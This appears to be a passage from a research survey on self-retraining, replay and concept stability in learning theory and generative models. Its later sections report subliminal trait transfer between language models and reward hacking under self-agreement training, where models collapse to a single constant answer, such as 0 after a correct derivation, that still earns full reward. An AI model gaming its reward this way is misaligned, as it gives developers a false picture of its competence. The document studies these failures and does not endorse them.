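Dmitriev and colleagues proved that the closure algorithm with the best $f$ makes at most $\mathrm{ExThD}(\mathcal H)$ mistakes, however long the game lasts. They also proved that in a long enough game, an adversary can force any learner to make $\Omega(\mathrm{ExThD}(\mathcal H))$ mistakes, meaning at least a fixed fraction of $\mathrm{ExThD}(\mathcal H)$.

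The lower bound reuses the idea of the trap. The adversary presents the examples on the longest ladder one by one and labels each "yes". A learner that accepts each example only when its label arrives makes a mistake on every one. A learner that accepts a later example before its label arrives has now given both answers for an example that is still open, which creates a trap. A learner that starts from the empty concept creates a trap if it accepts more than the closure of the true labels, and it gains nothing by accepting less.

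This supports the conjecture. When a learner trains on its own labels, the best available strategy widens the concept only as much as the true labels require, which is how a conservative concept is supposed to grow.

### Learners that must stay within the class

The intersection of two candidates may not be a candidate. This matters for a proper learner, which may hold only concepts from the class, while an improper learner may hold others. A class is intersection-closed if every intersection of its members is also a member. In the replay game, if no reference labelling $f$ makes $\mathcal H^f$ intersection-closed, an adversary can make any proper learner's mistakes grow without limit.

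Suppose every candidate consists of two separate ranges, such as small screwdriver sizes and large ones. After true "yes" labels for 2, 5 and 8, a proper learner must cover the gap between 2 and 5 or the gap between 5 and 8, because one of its two ranges has to contain at least two of those numbers. Neither gap has any support. If the learner started out rejecting everything, the numbers in the gap it covers are now in the trap region.

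The closure algorithm avoids the trap by accepting only 2, 5 and 8, the intersection of all the pairs of ranges that fit. It makes at most about as many mistakes as there are possible examples, but it has only memorized its data, like the concept that contains only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. Whether it generalizes usefully depends on the class, because it fills in everything between its examples when the class is single ranges but nothing when the class is pairs of ranges.

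### A learner that starts by accepting everything

The choice of $f$ weakens the link to conservatism. For the ten numbers, suppose the default is "6 or more", which is also where the halving learner starts. After a true "no" for 6, the closure algorithm moves only to "7 or more", the smallest change from the default that fits. It still accepts 7 and 8, so it creates no trap. The true limit can lie on only one side of the default, and each side has five numbers, so this learner makes at most five mistakes, while the learner that starts with the empty concept can make ten. The extended threshold dimension of this class is therefore 5, and the learner that achieves it starts by accepting half of the numbers.

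The default can also be "accept everything". The learner then ignores every "yes" and narrows only when it receives a "no" for a number it accepts. By symmetry, it is as robust as the conservative learner, but its errors are all false positives, whereas the conservative learner's are all false negatives.

For some classes, a learner makes far fewer mistakes if it starts by accepting everything. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 burritos and at most one is poisoned. A learner that starts by rejecting them all may need a true "yes" for each good burrito, which could mean 1,000 mistakes. A learner that starts by accepting them all makes at most one, because a single true "no" identifies the bad burrito. Dmitriev and colleagues use a class of this form to show that the choice of $f$ can matter enormously. But the learner that starts by accepting everything will accept a poisoned burrito until someone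 labels it, a mistake the other learner never makes.

All these learners are protected because they change their answer on each example at most once, and only when a true label requires it. A wrongly accepted burrito and a wrongly rejected one each count as one mistake, so the mistake count cannot favour a narrow concept over a broad one. A designer who wants a narrow concept has to choose an empty default for other reasons and accept the longer ladder.

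Finding the best default is also hard. Dmitriev and colleagues give an efficient method for the simplest classes, those of VC dimension 1, where no two examples can receive all four combinations of labels from concepts in the class. They left the problem open for general classes. Manurangsi (2026) partly answers it in *On the Computational Complexity of (Extended) Threshold Dimension and (Semi-)Ladder Index*. Computing $\mathrm{ExThD}$ is both NP-hard and co-NP-hard even when the whole class is written out as a table, so there is probably no fast algorithm that works for every class. Under a stronger but common assumption, no fast algorithm can even approximate it reasonably well for every class.

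### Remembering the old concept

These guarantees depend on the learner keeping its current concept. In the replay game, the closure algorithm computes its limit from that concept together with the new example. If it receives 100 numbers drawn from its own range, all of them lie inside the range and the limit stays where it is. The interval learner that takes its largest example as its limit also uses closure, but under replacement each generation computes its limit from the new sample alone, so its range shrinks every time. Any learner that discarded its current concept in the same way would lose the guarantee, however narrow that concept was.

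A learner that remembers can still learn nothing if the adversary only replays old labels, because no label then rules out any candidate. As Dmitriev and colleagues point out, a conservative learner that starts with the empty concept in this case receives "no" for every example, keeps the empty concept forever and can finish without a mistake. A loop that passes on only the model's own labels is a game of this kind. The mistake bound counts how often true labels have to correct the learner, which never happens in such a loop.

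Memory also has a disadvantage. The closure algorithm never contracts, so it cannot undo a false "yes" that comes from outside. Suppose the true concept is "4 or more" and an annotator mistakenly labels 2 as "yes". No earlier concept accepted 2, so the learner treats the label as true, moves to "2 or more" and accepts 2 and 3 from then on. The version of NELL that never withdrew a belief had the same weakness. The replay game excludes such errors from outside by assuming that every label is either true or an exact replay.

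When the labels are correct, closure also has the advantage that extra examples cannot increase its error, even if an adversary chooses them. *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (Johny, 2026) studies an adversary who sees a learner's random training sample and then adds any number of correctly labeled examples. For some classes, these additions can raise every learner's error by a logarithmic factor, because the learner can no longer treat its data as a random sample. The closure algorithm avoids this because it never accepts anything outside the true concept. Its only errors are missed members, and more correct labels can only shrink the set of members it misses.

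For an intersection-closed class of VC dimension $d$ and a random sample of $n$ examples, its expected error stays at or below

$$\frac{21d+34}{n}$$

whatever correct examples the adversary adds. Rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides have $d=4$, so 10,000 examples limit the expected error to about 1.2 percent. Johny attributes the immunity to the learner and the error rate to the class.

Johny's result also indicates that a closure learner can safely recycle its own "yes" labels. They are all correct, so adding them to the training set changes nothing. Its "no" labels may be wrong because they include every member it has not yet learned, and a training procedure that treated them as true negatives could permanently exclude valid cases. The closure algorithm in the replay game avoids this by ignoring the "no" labels.

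All of this assumes that the true concept belongs to the class. Suppose a learner represents burritos by a few measurements and assumes that the safe ones form a convex shape. If the safe burritos surround a pocket of unsafe ones, the convex hull of safe examples can include the pocket. Closure then produces edge cases even though every label was correct. For a concept such as "burrito", the only classes known to contain the true concept are so rich that closure amounts to memorization.

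### The price of robustness

A learner can make many more mistakes in the replay game than in ordinary learning. With a million numbers instead of ten, the halving learner makes at most 19 mistakes when all labels are true, but an adversary in the replay game can force any learner to make about half a million. The gap can be even wider for other classes. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a class that combines concepts that accept exactly one item with concepts that accept all but one. An ordinary learner can learn this class with a small, fixed number of mistakes however many items there are, while under replay the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of items.

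Random examples make the game much easier. If the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the adversary controls only the labels, the conservative threshold learner errs only when an example falls below all the positive ones so far. The chance of this at round $t$ is at most $1/t$, so the expected total after a million rounds is at most

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 14.4$$

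This favourable result does not carry over to concepts with many dimensions. For convex shapes in $d\ge 2$ dimensions, with random examples spread out inside the shape, the closure algorithm's expected number of mistakes after $T$ rounds grows at most as

$$T^{\frac{d-1}{d+1}}$$

and in the worst case no learner can improve on that rate. After a million rounds this is about 100 for a concept with two measurements and about 80,000 for one with ten, ignoring constant factors that also depend on the dimension. As the number of dimensions rises, more and more valid examples fall outside the convex hull of the earlier ones. A conservative learner with a realistic description of screwdrivers would therefore reject many good ones for a long time.

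### Generators that receive their own outputs

The problem is different for a generator, because it produces examples as well as learning from them. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a generator that receives examples from an unknown target and must eventually produce only new members of it. As before, the generator knows the class of possible targets. The adversary may mix any of the generator's earlier outputs, including its errors, into the examples.

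The generator's outputs must stay inside the target. Whether replay makes this harder depends on how strong a guarantee one wants. In uniform generation, the same number of distinct examples is enough for every target in the class. In non-uniform generation, that number may depend on the target. Generation in the limit is an even weaker guarantee. The adversary must eventually show every member of the target, and the time until success may depend on the order in which it shows them. In proper generation, the generator must name a whole concept that belongs to the class and lies inside the target, instead of producing one example at a time.

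| Guarantee | Finite class | Countable class | Any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Non-uniform | no effect | replay can prevent it | replay can prevent it |
| In the limit | no effect | no effect | replay can prevent it |
| Proper, in the limit | replay can prevent it | replay can prevent it | replay can prevent it |

A class is countable if its members can be listed, even if the list never ends. For at least one such class, the guarantee is possible only without replay.

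Uniform generation survives because the generator knows in advance how many distinct examples it needs and can repeat the first example it received until it has that many. The first example must be true, since the generator had not yet produced any output that could be replayed. Repeating it adds no false examples, so all the examples the generator has collected by the time it stops repeating are true.

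In non-uniform generation, the number of examples a generator needs can depend on the unknown target. The counterexample in Racca and colleagues' proof uses one target that contains all the positive whole numbers and, for each $n$, a target $h_n$ that contains the numbers from 1 to $n$, zero and all the negative whole numbers. Suppose a generator worked for all these targets and needed five examples when the target is the positive numbers. The adversary shows it 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, then returns each of its outputs as the next example.

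If the target is the positive numbers, the generator must now produce new positive numbers forever, such as 6, 7 and 8. But the same sequence is also legitimate when the target is $h_5$, because 1 to 5 belong to $h_5$ and everything later is a replay of the generator's own guesses, which may be wrong. After enough distinct examples, the generator must therefore also stay inside $h_5$. The two targets share only the numbers 1 to 5, which the adversary has already shown, so no new output can satisfy both requirements.

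This argument does not apply to generation in the limit, because the adversary must eventually show every member of the target. If the target is $h_5$, the adversary must eventually show zero. As long as the generator has never produced zero itself, seeing zero proves that the target is not the positive numbers.

Racca and colleagues base Witness Protection, their algorithm for countable classes, on this observation. A witness is an example that belongs to one remaining candidate but not to another that comes earlier in the list. For each such pair, the algorithm picks the first available witness and does not output it while both candidates remain, even if it is a valid example. If that witness later appears among the examples, it cannot be a replay, so the algorithm can safely eliminate the candidate that excludes it.

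For uncountable classes this can fail, and in Racca and colleagues' construction a single replayed example is enough to cause the failure.

Proper generation can fail with only four candidates. Two contain zero and all the positive numbers, plus −1 in one and −2 in the other. The other two are their mirror images, with zero and all the negative numbers, plus 1 in one and 2 in the other. The adversary starts with zero, which belongs to all four. Suppose the generator names the mirror-image candidate that contains 1. The proper version lets the adversary replay any member of a concept the generator has named, so it can show −1 and −2, followed by every positive number. The target could then be either of the two mostly positive candidates, and no later example can distinguish them. A safe answer would have to lie inside both, but their intersection is not one of the four candidates. The learner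 restricted to two ranges failed because it also could not use an intersection.

A generator that can produce single examples has no such difficulty here, because it can keep producing new positive numbers.

To apply these methods, a developer would have to recognize a model's earlier outputs. Racca and colleagues compare this with data cleaning and watermarking, which adds a detectable pattern to generated text. Their generators are deterministic, so each one can recompute its past outputs exactly. Generated text on the web may be paraphrased, edited or mixed with human writing, and the theory does not cover those cases.

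### Valid but narrow

A generator can keep all its outputs inside the target, which learning theorists call validity, and still have hardly any breadth. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator for the positive whole numbers that produces only powers of 10.

The tension between validity and breadth goes back to Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), which introduced this kind of generation. In its later phases, their algorithm keeps narrowing its possible outputs to make sure they fall inside the target. Kalavasis and colleagues describe how the generator at first covers a lot but makes errors, then gives up breadth to become valid as it sees more examples.

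The loss of breadth need not be severe. Kleinberg and Wei rank the members of the target, for example by importance, and measure breadth by density, which is the share of the top $n$ that the generator produces before they appear in its data, as $n$ grows. A deterministic generator can guarantee a share of one half but no more, even if it knows the target, because the adversary can keep showing the highest-ranked member still left.

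Cai and colleagues reach a guaranteed share of one half with a small change to the original algorithm. That algorithm considers more and more of the narrower candidates in a nested series over time, and narrowing too early caused most of its loss. The new version considers further candidates only after its current guess has stayed the same for a long time, and this waiting time doubles at each step. By the time an example shows that the guess was too narrow, the generator has already produced many valid outputs from it. If the generator can also choose at random, and the adversary cannot react to its choices, the guaranteed share rises to $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent.

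A generator whose coverage averages one half can still have large gaps. For example, it might cover most kinds of screwdriver well but almost never produce a jeweller's screwdriver. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) therefore measures coverage within every large region of the target. It finds that for some countable classes, every generator that eventually becomes valid must leave arbitrarily large regions nearly empty.

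Kleinberg and Wei (2026) work out how much local coverage is possible in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*. When the examples lie along a single line, one generator can achieve the best possible coverage for every target in the class at once. With two or more dimensions, the generator that does best for one target may have to do worse for another, so its designer has to decide which targets matter most. Language models represent text in many dimensions, so the second case is more relevant. A generator that avoids edge cases may therefore have to neglect some rare valid cases, and theory alone does not determine which.

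These density results assume that all the examples are true. Replay adds another source of narrowness, because Witness Protection withholds valid examples to keep them useful as evidence. It withholds at most one example for each pair of remaining candidates, so with 100 candidates it can withhold up to 4,950 at a time. Racca and colleagues leave open how broad a generator can remain when its own outputs return as data.

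## Can a concept be stable without being conservative?

A concept can be stable without being conservative. Accepting everything is the least conservative concept possible, yet it is among the most stable. A classifier that accepts everything labels every example "yes", and a new classifier trained on those labels also learns to accept everything, regardless of the sample size or the number of generations. A bad boundary can be as stable as a good one because stability compares a relearned concept only with the concept before it, not with $K$, the set of things that people meant to include.

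Even if nobody would trust such a concept at the start, because it gets Yudkowsky's 4, 14 and 28 wrong, a retraining loop can reach it from a more plausible one. A learner that picks the simplest rule that fits will move from "all odd numbers" to "all numbers" when it sees only positive examples, and then stay there. Someone who took the second generation as the baseline would record perfect stability from then on.

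A concept that contains only its training examples can also be stable. If a model has memorized the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers and outputs all of them, the next model can memorize the same set. A conservative concept must allow new instances, and anyone can check this by asking the model for a new screwdriver. But that check is separate from stability, and there is no equally easy check for a concept that is too broad, because someone would have to find the strange cases it accepts.

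### Networks trained to leave their own outputs alone

Image researchers met the same problem when they made a kind of stability the goal of training. Shocher, Dravid and colleagues (2023), in *Idempotent Generative Network*, trained a network $f$ to turn random noise into images. They wanted the network to be idempotent, which means that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once:

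$$f(f(z)) = f(z)$$

They also wanted the network to return real images unchanged. Its concept of a realistic image is then the set of images it returns as they are. Unlike in a retraining loop, the same network processes its own output, and no new network learns from it. But both procedures can be used to find something that stays the same when the procedure is repeated.

Neither requirement keeps the set small. The identity map, which returns every input unchanged, meets both perfectly. The number example has many such solutions. Suppose $f$ takes any whole number and returns a whole number, and the real examples are 3, 5, 13 and 19:

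| What $f$ returns | Idempotent? | Leaves the examples alone? | Numbers it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | yes | no | 1 |
| The nearest of the four examples | yes | yes | 4 |
| The nearest odd number from 3 to 19 | yes | yes | 9 |
| The nearest odd number | yes | yes | infinitely many |
| The number itself | yes | yes | all |

Shocher and colleagues found that training for idempotence even encourages the accepted set to grow. If the network changes its own output $f(z)$ when it processes it again, training can correct this in two ways. It can improve the output so that it falls inside the accepted set, or it can widen the set until it includes the output. To block the second way, they added a tightness term. Let $\bar f$ be a frozen copy of the current network, and let $d(g, y)$ be the distance between an image $y$ and what a network $g$ makes of it. The full loss is the average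 over real images $x$ and noise $z$ of

$$d(f, x) + w_1\,d(\bar f, f(z)) - w_2\,d(f, \bar f(z))$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the strength of the last two terms. The second term improves the outputs without changing the set. The third, the tightness term, pushes the network to reject what it has just produced, while the first protects the real images.

Shocher and colleagues proved that the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones under ideal conditions, including a network large enough to fully minimize both parts of the loss. Later work keeps the separate term. *Score-based Idempotent Distillation of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists a minimal accepted set as a third principle, alongside idempotence and returning real images unchanged. *A Non-Adversarial Approach to Idempotent Generative Modelling* (2025) adds that idempotence and reconstruction do not guarantee coverage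 of all the real data.

Stability and tightness together produce the right set in theory, but this gives the conjecture only limited support. The tightness term needs real images to tighten around, and a loop that runs only on its own outputs has none. The term also acts only on images that the network produces from noise, so the loss is the same whether or not the accepted set includes a bizarre image that the network would leave unchanged but never produces.

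### Rare is not the same as wrong

Retraining mostly removes a concept's rare members. This would make the concept more conservative if those members didn't belong in it, but often they do. A jeweller's screwdriver, for example, can easily drop out by chance, although it is a real screwdriver.

Retraining can be much less likely to remove a poisoned burrito. Suppose a model describes burritos by weight, temperature and visible ingredients, and one ordinary combination makes up 30 percent of its outputs. The chance that this combination is missing from 100 examples is about 3 in $10^{16}$. Poison changes none of these features, so a poisoned burrito with this combination has the same description as a harmless one, and every generation will accept both or reject both.

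The obvious remedy is to record more features. A chemical analysis would make botulinum toxin stand out, but someone has to think of the analysis first. Taylor and colleagues discuss a similar problem. In their example, a system must put a sandwich in a room, and it learns from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. A printed picture, a rock of the right weight and a deceived person would produce the same readings as a real sandwich. They doubt that more elaborate sensors would be enough for a very capable system. They suggest describing a situation by what can be predicted from it about later observations, because moving the camera would reveal that the sandwich is paper. Even this could fail if the system fed its own sensors a simulation. Retraining on the original descriptions cannot supply the missing information.

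Sampling also rarely produces the outputs that a strong optimizer would find. Suppose a screwdriver concept gives a probability of one in a billion to some bizarre object that happens to be the cheapest to make. A retraining loop that runs for 20 generations with 10,000 outputs each has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing it. A system that draws a billion candidates and keeps the cheapest has a 63 percent chance of finding it, and thirty rounds of keeping the better of two outputs amount to a slightly larger search. An optimizer that can improve its candidates step by step may need far fewer attempts. The concept can therefore look stable in every generation and still fail the first time someone optimizes for it.

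A loop could instead retrain the model on its highest-scoring outputs to target these regions. But conservative concepts also move under selection, so movement alone would no longer distinguish them from loose ones. Their endpoints might, since the narrow range of odd numbers ended at 19, a valid member, and the loose one ended at 99. Judging the endpoint requires someone who knows what the concept was supposed to include.

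### Traits that the examples do not show

The conjecture assumes that if a concept survives being relearned from its own instances, the instances must have determined it. Experiments on subliminal learning cast doubt on this. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though the outputs have no visible connection to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and a version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

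Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed the same basic design. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 replies that contained only numbers and separators, and trained a student model on them without showing it the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favorite animal was, 100 times each. When the teacher was told it loved wolves, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training and in up to 50.4 percent afterwards, if both training and testing used the model's default opening instructions. When those instructions identified the model as ChatGPT instead of Qwen, the figure reached 97.9 percent.

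The usual explanation depends on teacher and student starting from the same model. Suppose both start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\Delta$. Let $J$ describe how the outputs for some input respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

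$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, whatever the input is about, so imitating the teacher on number sequences tends to move the student toward the weights that make the teacher express a love of wolves. If the student starts from different weights, most of the difference between the two models' outputs is unrelated to $\Delta$, and the argument no longer applies.

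Several experiments are consistent with this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two model families, OLMo and Qwen. A Qwen student with an OLMo teacher that preferred cats named cats 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent for the untrained Qwen model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills can pass between models in the same way. A student became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters after training on a better letter-counting model's answers to unrelated instructions, but a student from another model family did not improve.

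A preference can still pass weakly to a student that doesn't share the teacher's base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on filtered number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. Among small Pythia models that shared the teacher's base model, 97 percent of students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The median gain among these was 35 percentage points. When the students differed from the teacher in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 percent still exceeded every control, but the median gain was only 0.8 points.

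Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models.

Retraining loops usually start each generation from the same base model or from its predecessor's weights, the conditions under which subliminal learning is strongest. Suppose a model's concept of a burrito allows burritos to contain radioactive iodine, but the 10,000 burritos it generates are all harmless. A successor trained on them might still inherit the loose boundary. The concept would then be stable because the two models' weights share a history, even though the examples would have supported a much narrower concept. This remains speculation, because the subliminal learning experiments tested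 preferences and skills rather than the boundaries of categories. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with a teacher that loves owls cannot even distinguish a student that acquires the preference from one that acquires only the concept of an owl.

Subliminal learning may also be too fragile to matter much. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights. With the largest add-on they tried, the wolf preference under the default instructions fell to 10.3 percent, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also weakened when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small model after training all its weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. Fragility is also a problem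 for stability tests, because the same concept could pass or fail depending on the size of the add-on.

### When agreement becomes the reward

A developer who believed that stable concepts were good ones might be tempted to train for stability directly. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-training loop that comes close to this, because it rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. In each step, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 16 mathematics problems 32 times each.

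At first this worked well. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new competition problems as before training. On two of the three training sets, it essentially matched a model trained with the correct answers. On the third, a set of about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while the reward rose sharply. The model now wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

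*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a stranger example. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, a model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers received the full reward. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that collapse in this way perform about as well on programming and general knowledge as before, so tests on other subjects could easily miss the problem.

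For a single problem, the reward amplifies whatever the model already prefers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a complete update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by a constant factor. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40 percent of the time and the right one 35 percent, and each round doubles the odds of the wrong answer. After ten rounds, the model gives the wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time. When He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using its confidence as the reward, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves that majority voting drives the most probable answer toward certainty, whether or not it is correct.

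This does not explain why different problems end up with the same answer. He and colleagues found that over 600 steps, training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and unstable with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. Weights that affect only one problem receive a small share of the training signal, while any weight that pushes all answers the same way receives a signal from every problem. With more problems, each takes longer to settle on its own answer, so the shared push has more time to grow.

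In Ding's simplest model, every problem has two possible answers. A number $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared weight affects each problem, and $a$ is the initial log-odds of the preferred answer. With three sampled answers per problem, the simulations put the critical number of problems at about

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln\left(F^\star/F(a)\right)}$$

where $F(a)$ is the speed at which a problem reinforces its preferred answer and $F^\star$ is the highest speed it can reach. If the model starts with 62 percent confidence in its preferred answers and $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold is about 500 problems. Doubling $\lambda$ lowers it to about 130. Nobody knows the right $\lambda$ for a large language model, and in a small transformer the theory ranked runs by risk better than it predicted which would collapse. But removing the shared direction from that transformer did prevent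 the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, make the best case for self-agreement. A model learns from many problems at once, so wrong majority answers do little harm if their errors point in unrelated directions and cancel out. To test this, they flipped some correct labels and compared the resulting training update with the one from the correct labels. A score of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative score means they point in partly opposite directions. With about 31 percent of the labels flipped at random, the score stayed at about 1. When they flipped the same share according to answer length, it fell to −0.13. Majority voting scored 0.997, so its errors behaved like the random ones.

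Wilson and colleagues still found that correct labels worked better. After 20 steps, the model's majority answers to 500 problems improved from 74.7 to 77.2 percent correct with self-agreement, and to 84.5 percent with correct labels. Their result is also less reassuring for loose concepts than for mathematics. A screwdriver rule that ignores size makes the same mistake about every tiny object, so its errors share a cause and would tend to reinforce one another.

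Measuring stability is safer than rewarding it, because a model that never trains on the score isn't pushed toward constant answers. The difference shrinks if developers test many models and keep the one that scores best. This also selects for agreement, though more slowly, and a model that always answers 0 would get the top score.

### Growth beyond the original boundary

Some weaker claims are still true despite these counterexamples. Let $C_0$ be the original concept and $C_t$ the concept after $t$ generations. Suppose the loop passes on only members of the current concept. The losses are the things in $C_0$ but not in $C_t$, and the gains are the things in $C_t$ but not in $C_0$.

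Losing range during retraining is weak evidence of whether a concept was conservative. Under replacement, even the closure learner loses part of its range in every generation, and a much looser range loses the same expected fraction.

Gains are more informative. In the first round, every example comes from inside $C_0$, so the examples contain no direct evidence for anything outside it. If the new model accepts something outside $C_0$, the addition comes from the learner's own bias, as when "all odd numbers" becomes "all numbers". The closure learner never does this if $C_0$ is among the concepts it can represent.

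Growth suggests that a concept is loose but doesn't prove it, because a learner that corrects for shrinkage will sometimes overshoot slightly, and a concept that was too narrow may grow to include valid cases it had missed. If, for illustration, 10 percent of conservative concepts and 60 percent of loose ones grew by more than some tolerance, seeing such growth would multiply the odds that a concept is loose by six. Seeing no such growth would multiply the odds that it is conservative by only 2.25. If instead 80 percent of both kinds shrank, seeing shrinkage would not change the odds.

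The cases a concept gains in retraining need to be counted separately from those it loses, because a concept can gain cases even as it shrinks overall. A burrito concept that loses a thousand valid recipes and gains one poisonous one has become smaller but less safe. A concept that accepts everything from the start can't gain any cases, so a lack of gains is informative only if the original concept is known to exclude at least some of the cases that matter.

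## What can a self-retraining run diagnose, and how should it be done?

A self-retraining run can show which way a concept changes under a given learner and loop, even when the change in one generation is too small to measure. Suppose a model loses 1 percent of its rare valid cases in each generation and is tested on 50 of them. The chance that all 50 remain is 60 percent after one generation and below 1 percent after ten. Chance errors also accumulate, but more slowly, because ten equal changes in the same direction add up to ten times one change, while ten independent random changes typically add up to only about three times one.

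Researchers already use this kind of magnification on systems whose weights stay fixed. In *Saying the Unsaid*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had a system describe a picture, draw a new picture from the description, and repeat. A drawing that looks partly like a cow and partly like a pig may pass for a cow in one round, but if the system then describes it as a pig, the next drawing will be based on a pig. With GPT-4o and DALL·E 3, a single object had disappeared or turned into something else after five rounds in 26.4 percent of cases. In tests with two different objects, 246 of 400 pairs stopped appearing together. For those 246, how long a pair lasted had almost no correlation with how similar the objects were in meaning or appearance, so the loop revealed something that ordinary similarity measures did not.

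### Steering away from the drift

If self-training predictably makes a model worse, the opposite change may make it better. Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, developed a method called SIMS from this idea. They generated images with a diffusion model and briefly trained a copy of the model on them. To make new images, they ran both models and steered away from the copy. If $s_r$ is the direction in which the original would change a noisy image and $s_s$ is the copy's direction, SIMS uses

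$$s = s_r - \omega\,(s_s - s_r)$$

where $\omega$ sets the strength of the correction. On ImageNet pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, the original model had an FID of 2.56, where lower is better. The copy trained on synthetic images had 6.07, and SIMS, using the same synthetic images, had 1.73. On three other collections of images, SIMS lowered the FID by 33 to 57 percent.

SIMS also reduced drift over many generations. In a test with two-dimensional bell curves, each generation trained on 1,000 real points plus synthetic points from the previous generation. With 1,000 synthetic points and ordinary training, the distance from the true distribution settled at 6.7 times its first-generation value. SIMS lowered this to 1.2 times with the same number of synthetic points, and with 125 synthetic points SIMS kept the distance from growing.

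SIMS roughly doubles the cost of generating an image because it runs two models. Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, avoid this by reversing the change in the weights themselves:

$$\theta_{\text{Neon}} = \theta_r - w\,(\theta_s - \theta_r)$$

Here $\theta_r$ are the original weights and $\theta_s$ are the weights after brief training on synthetic images. Neon improved one ImageNet model's FID from 1.28 to 1.02 with 0.36 percent more training. It reached 1.05 with as few as 1,000 synthetic images. *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples* (2026) describes a variant that leaves the model unchanged and trains only a small add-on.

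The reversal can help when a model's distribution is too narrow, but it does harm when the distribution is already too wide. Suppose the true distribution is a bell curve with variance 1, and the model has learned a variance of 0.9. Its sampler favours typical outputs, so the outputs have only 80 percent of the model's variance, or 0.72. Training that moves the model halfway toward its outputs reduces its variance to 0.81. Applying the opposite change to the original model raises its variance from 0.9 to 0.99, which is almost exactly right. If the model had started at 1.1, the same training would have brought it to 0.99, and the reversal would have pushed it to 1.21.

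Neon therefore works only if self-training pushes the weights in the opposite direction from training on additional real data. Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk proved that this happens when the sampler favours typical outputs and the model is already close to the best one. With a sampler that favours unusual outputs, the correction would make a good model worse.

The correction mainly restores a concept's breadth. As Neon's strength increased, recall rose to a peak and then fell, while precision fell throughout. The model recovered rare valid images, but more of its images also lay far from any real one. Reversing the drift may therefore help a concept that has become too narrow, but it doesn't protect against edge cases and may add some.

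Different types of models can also share a direction of drift. Neon improved one model's FID from 1.97 to 1.59 using synthetic images from a different type of model. Corrupted real photographs gave no improvement, so the useful signal came from biases that the two models shared. A deliberately weakened model can also supply such a signal. On the larger ImageNet images, steering away from a smaller, less trained model gave an FID of 1.34, better than SIMS.

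### Measuring drift between pictures and words

Diagnosing a concept requires knowing what changed as well as how much. *The Telephone Game* (Mollah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared seven systems that can both describe and draw pictures. Each system alternated between the two tasks, starting from either a caption or a picture, and the researchers checked every output against the original.

Their Mean Cumulative Drift (MCD) uses numerical representations of texts and images, called embeddings. If $S(g)$ is the average similarity between the originals and the outputs of generation $g$, then

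$$\text{MCD} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} S(g)$$

Despite the name, a higher value means less drift. A second measure, Multi-Generation GenEval (MGG), uses an object detector to check whether each picture still contains the right objects, in the right number, colors and positions.

BAGEL, a model with 14 billion parameters, did best on both measures, and VILA-U did poorly on both. Show-o scored about as well as BAGEL in the first two generations and fell behind only later. The MGG scores of VILA-U and the smaller of two Janus models fell to less than half their first values within a few generations.

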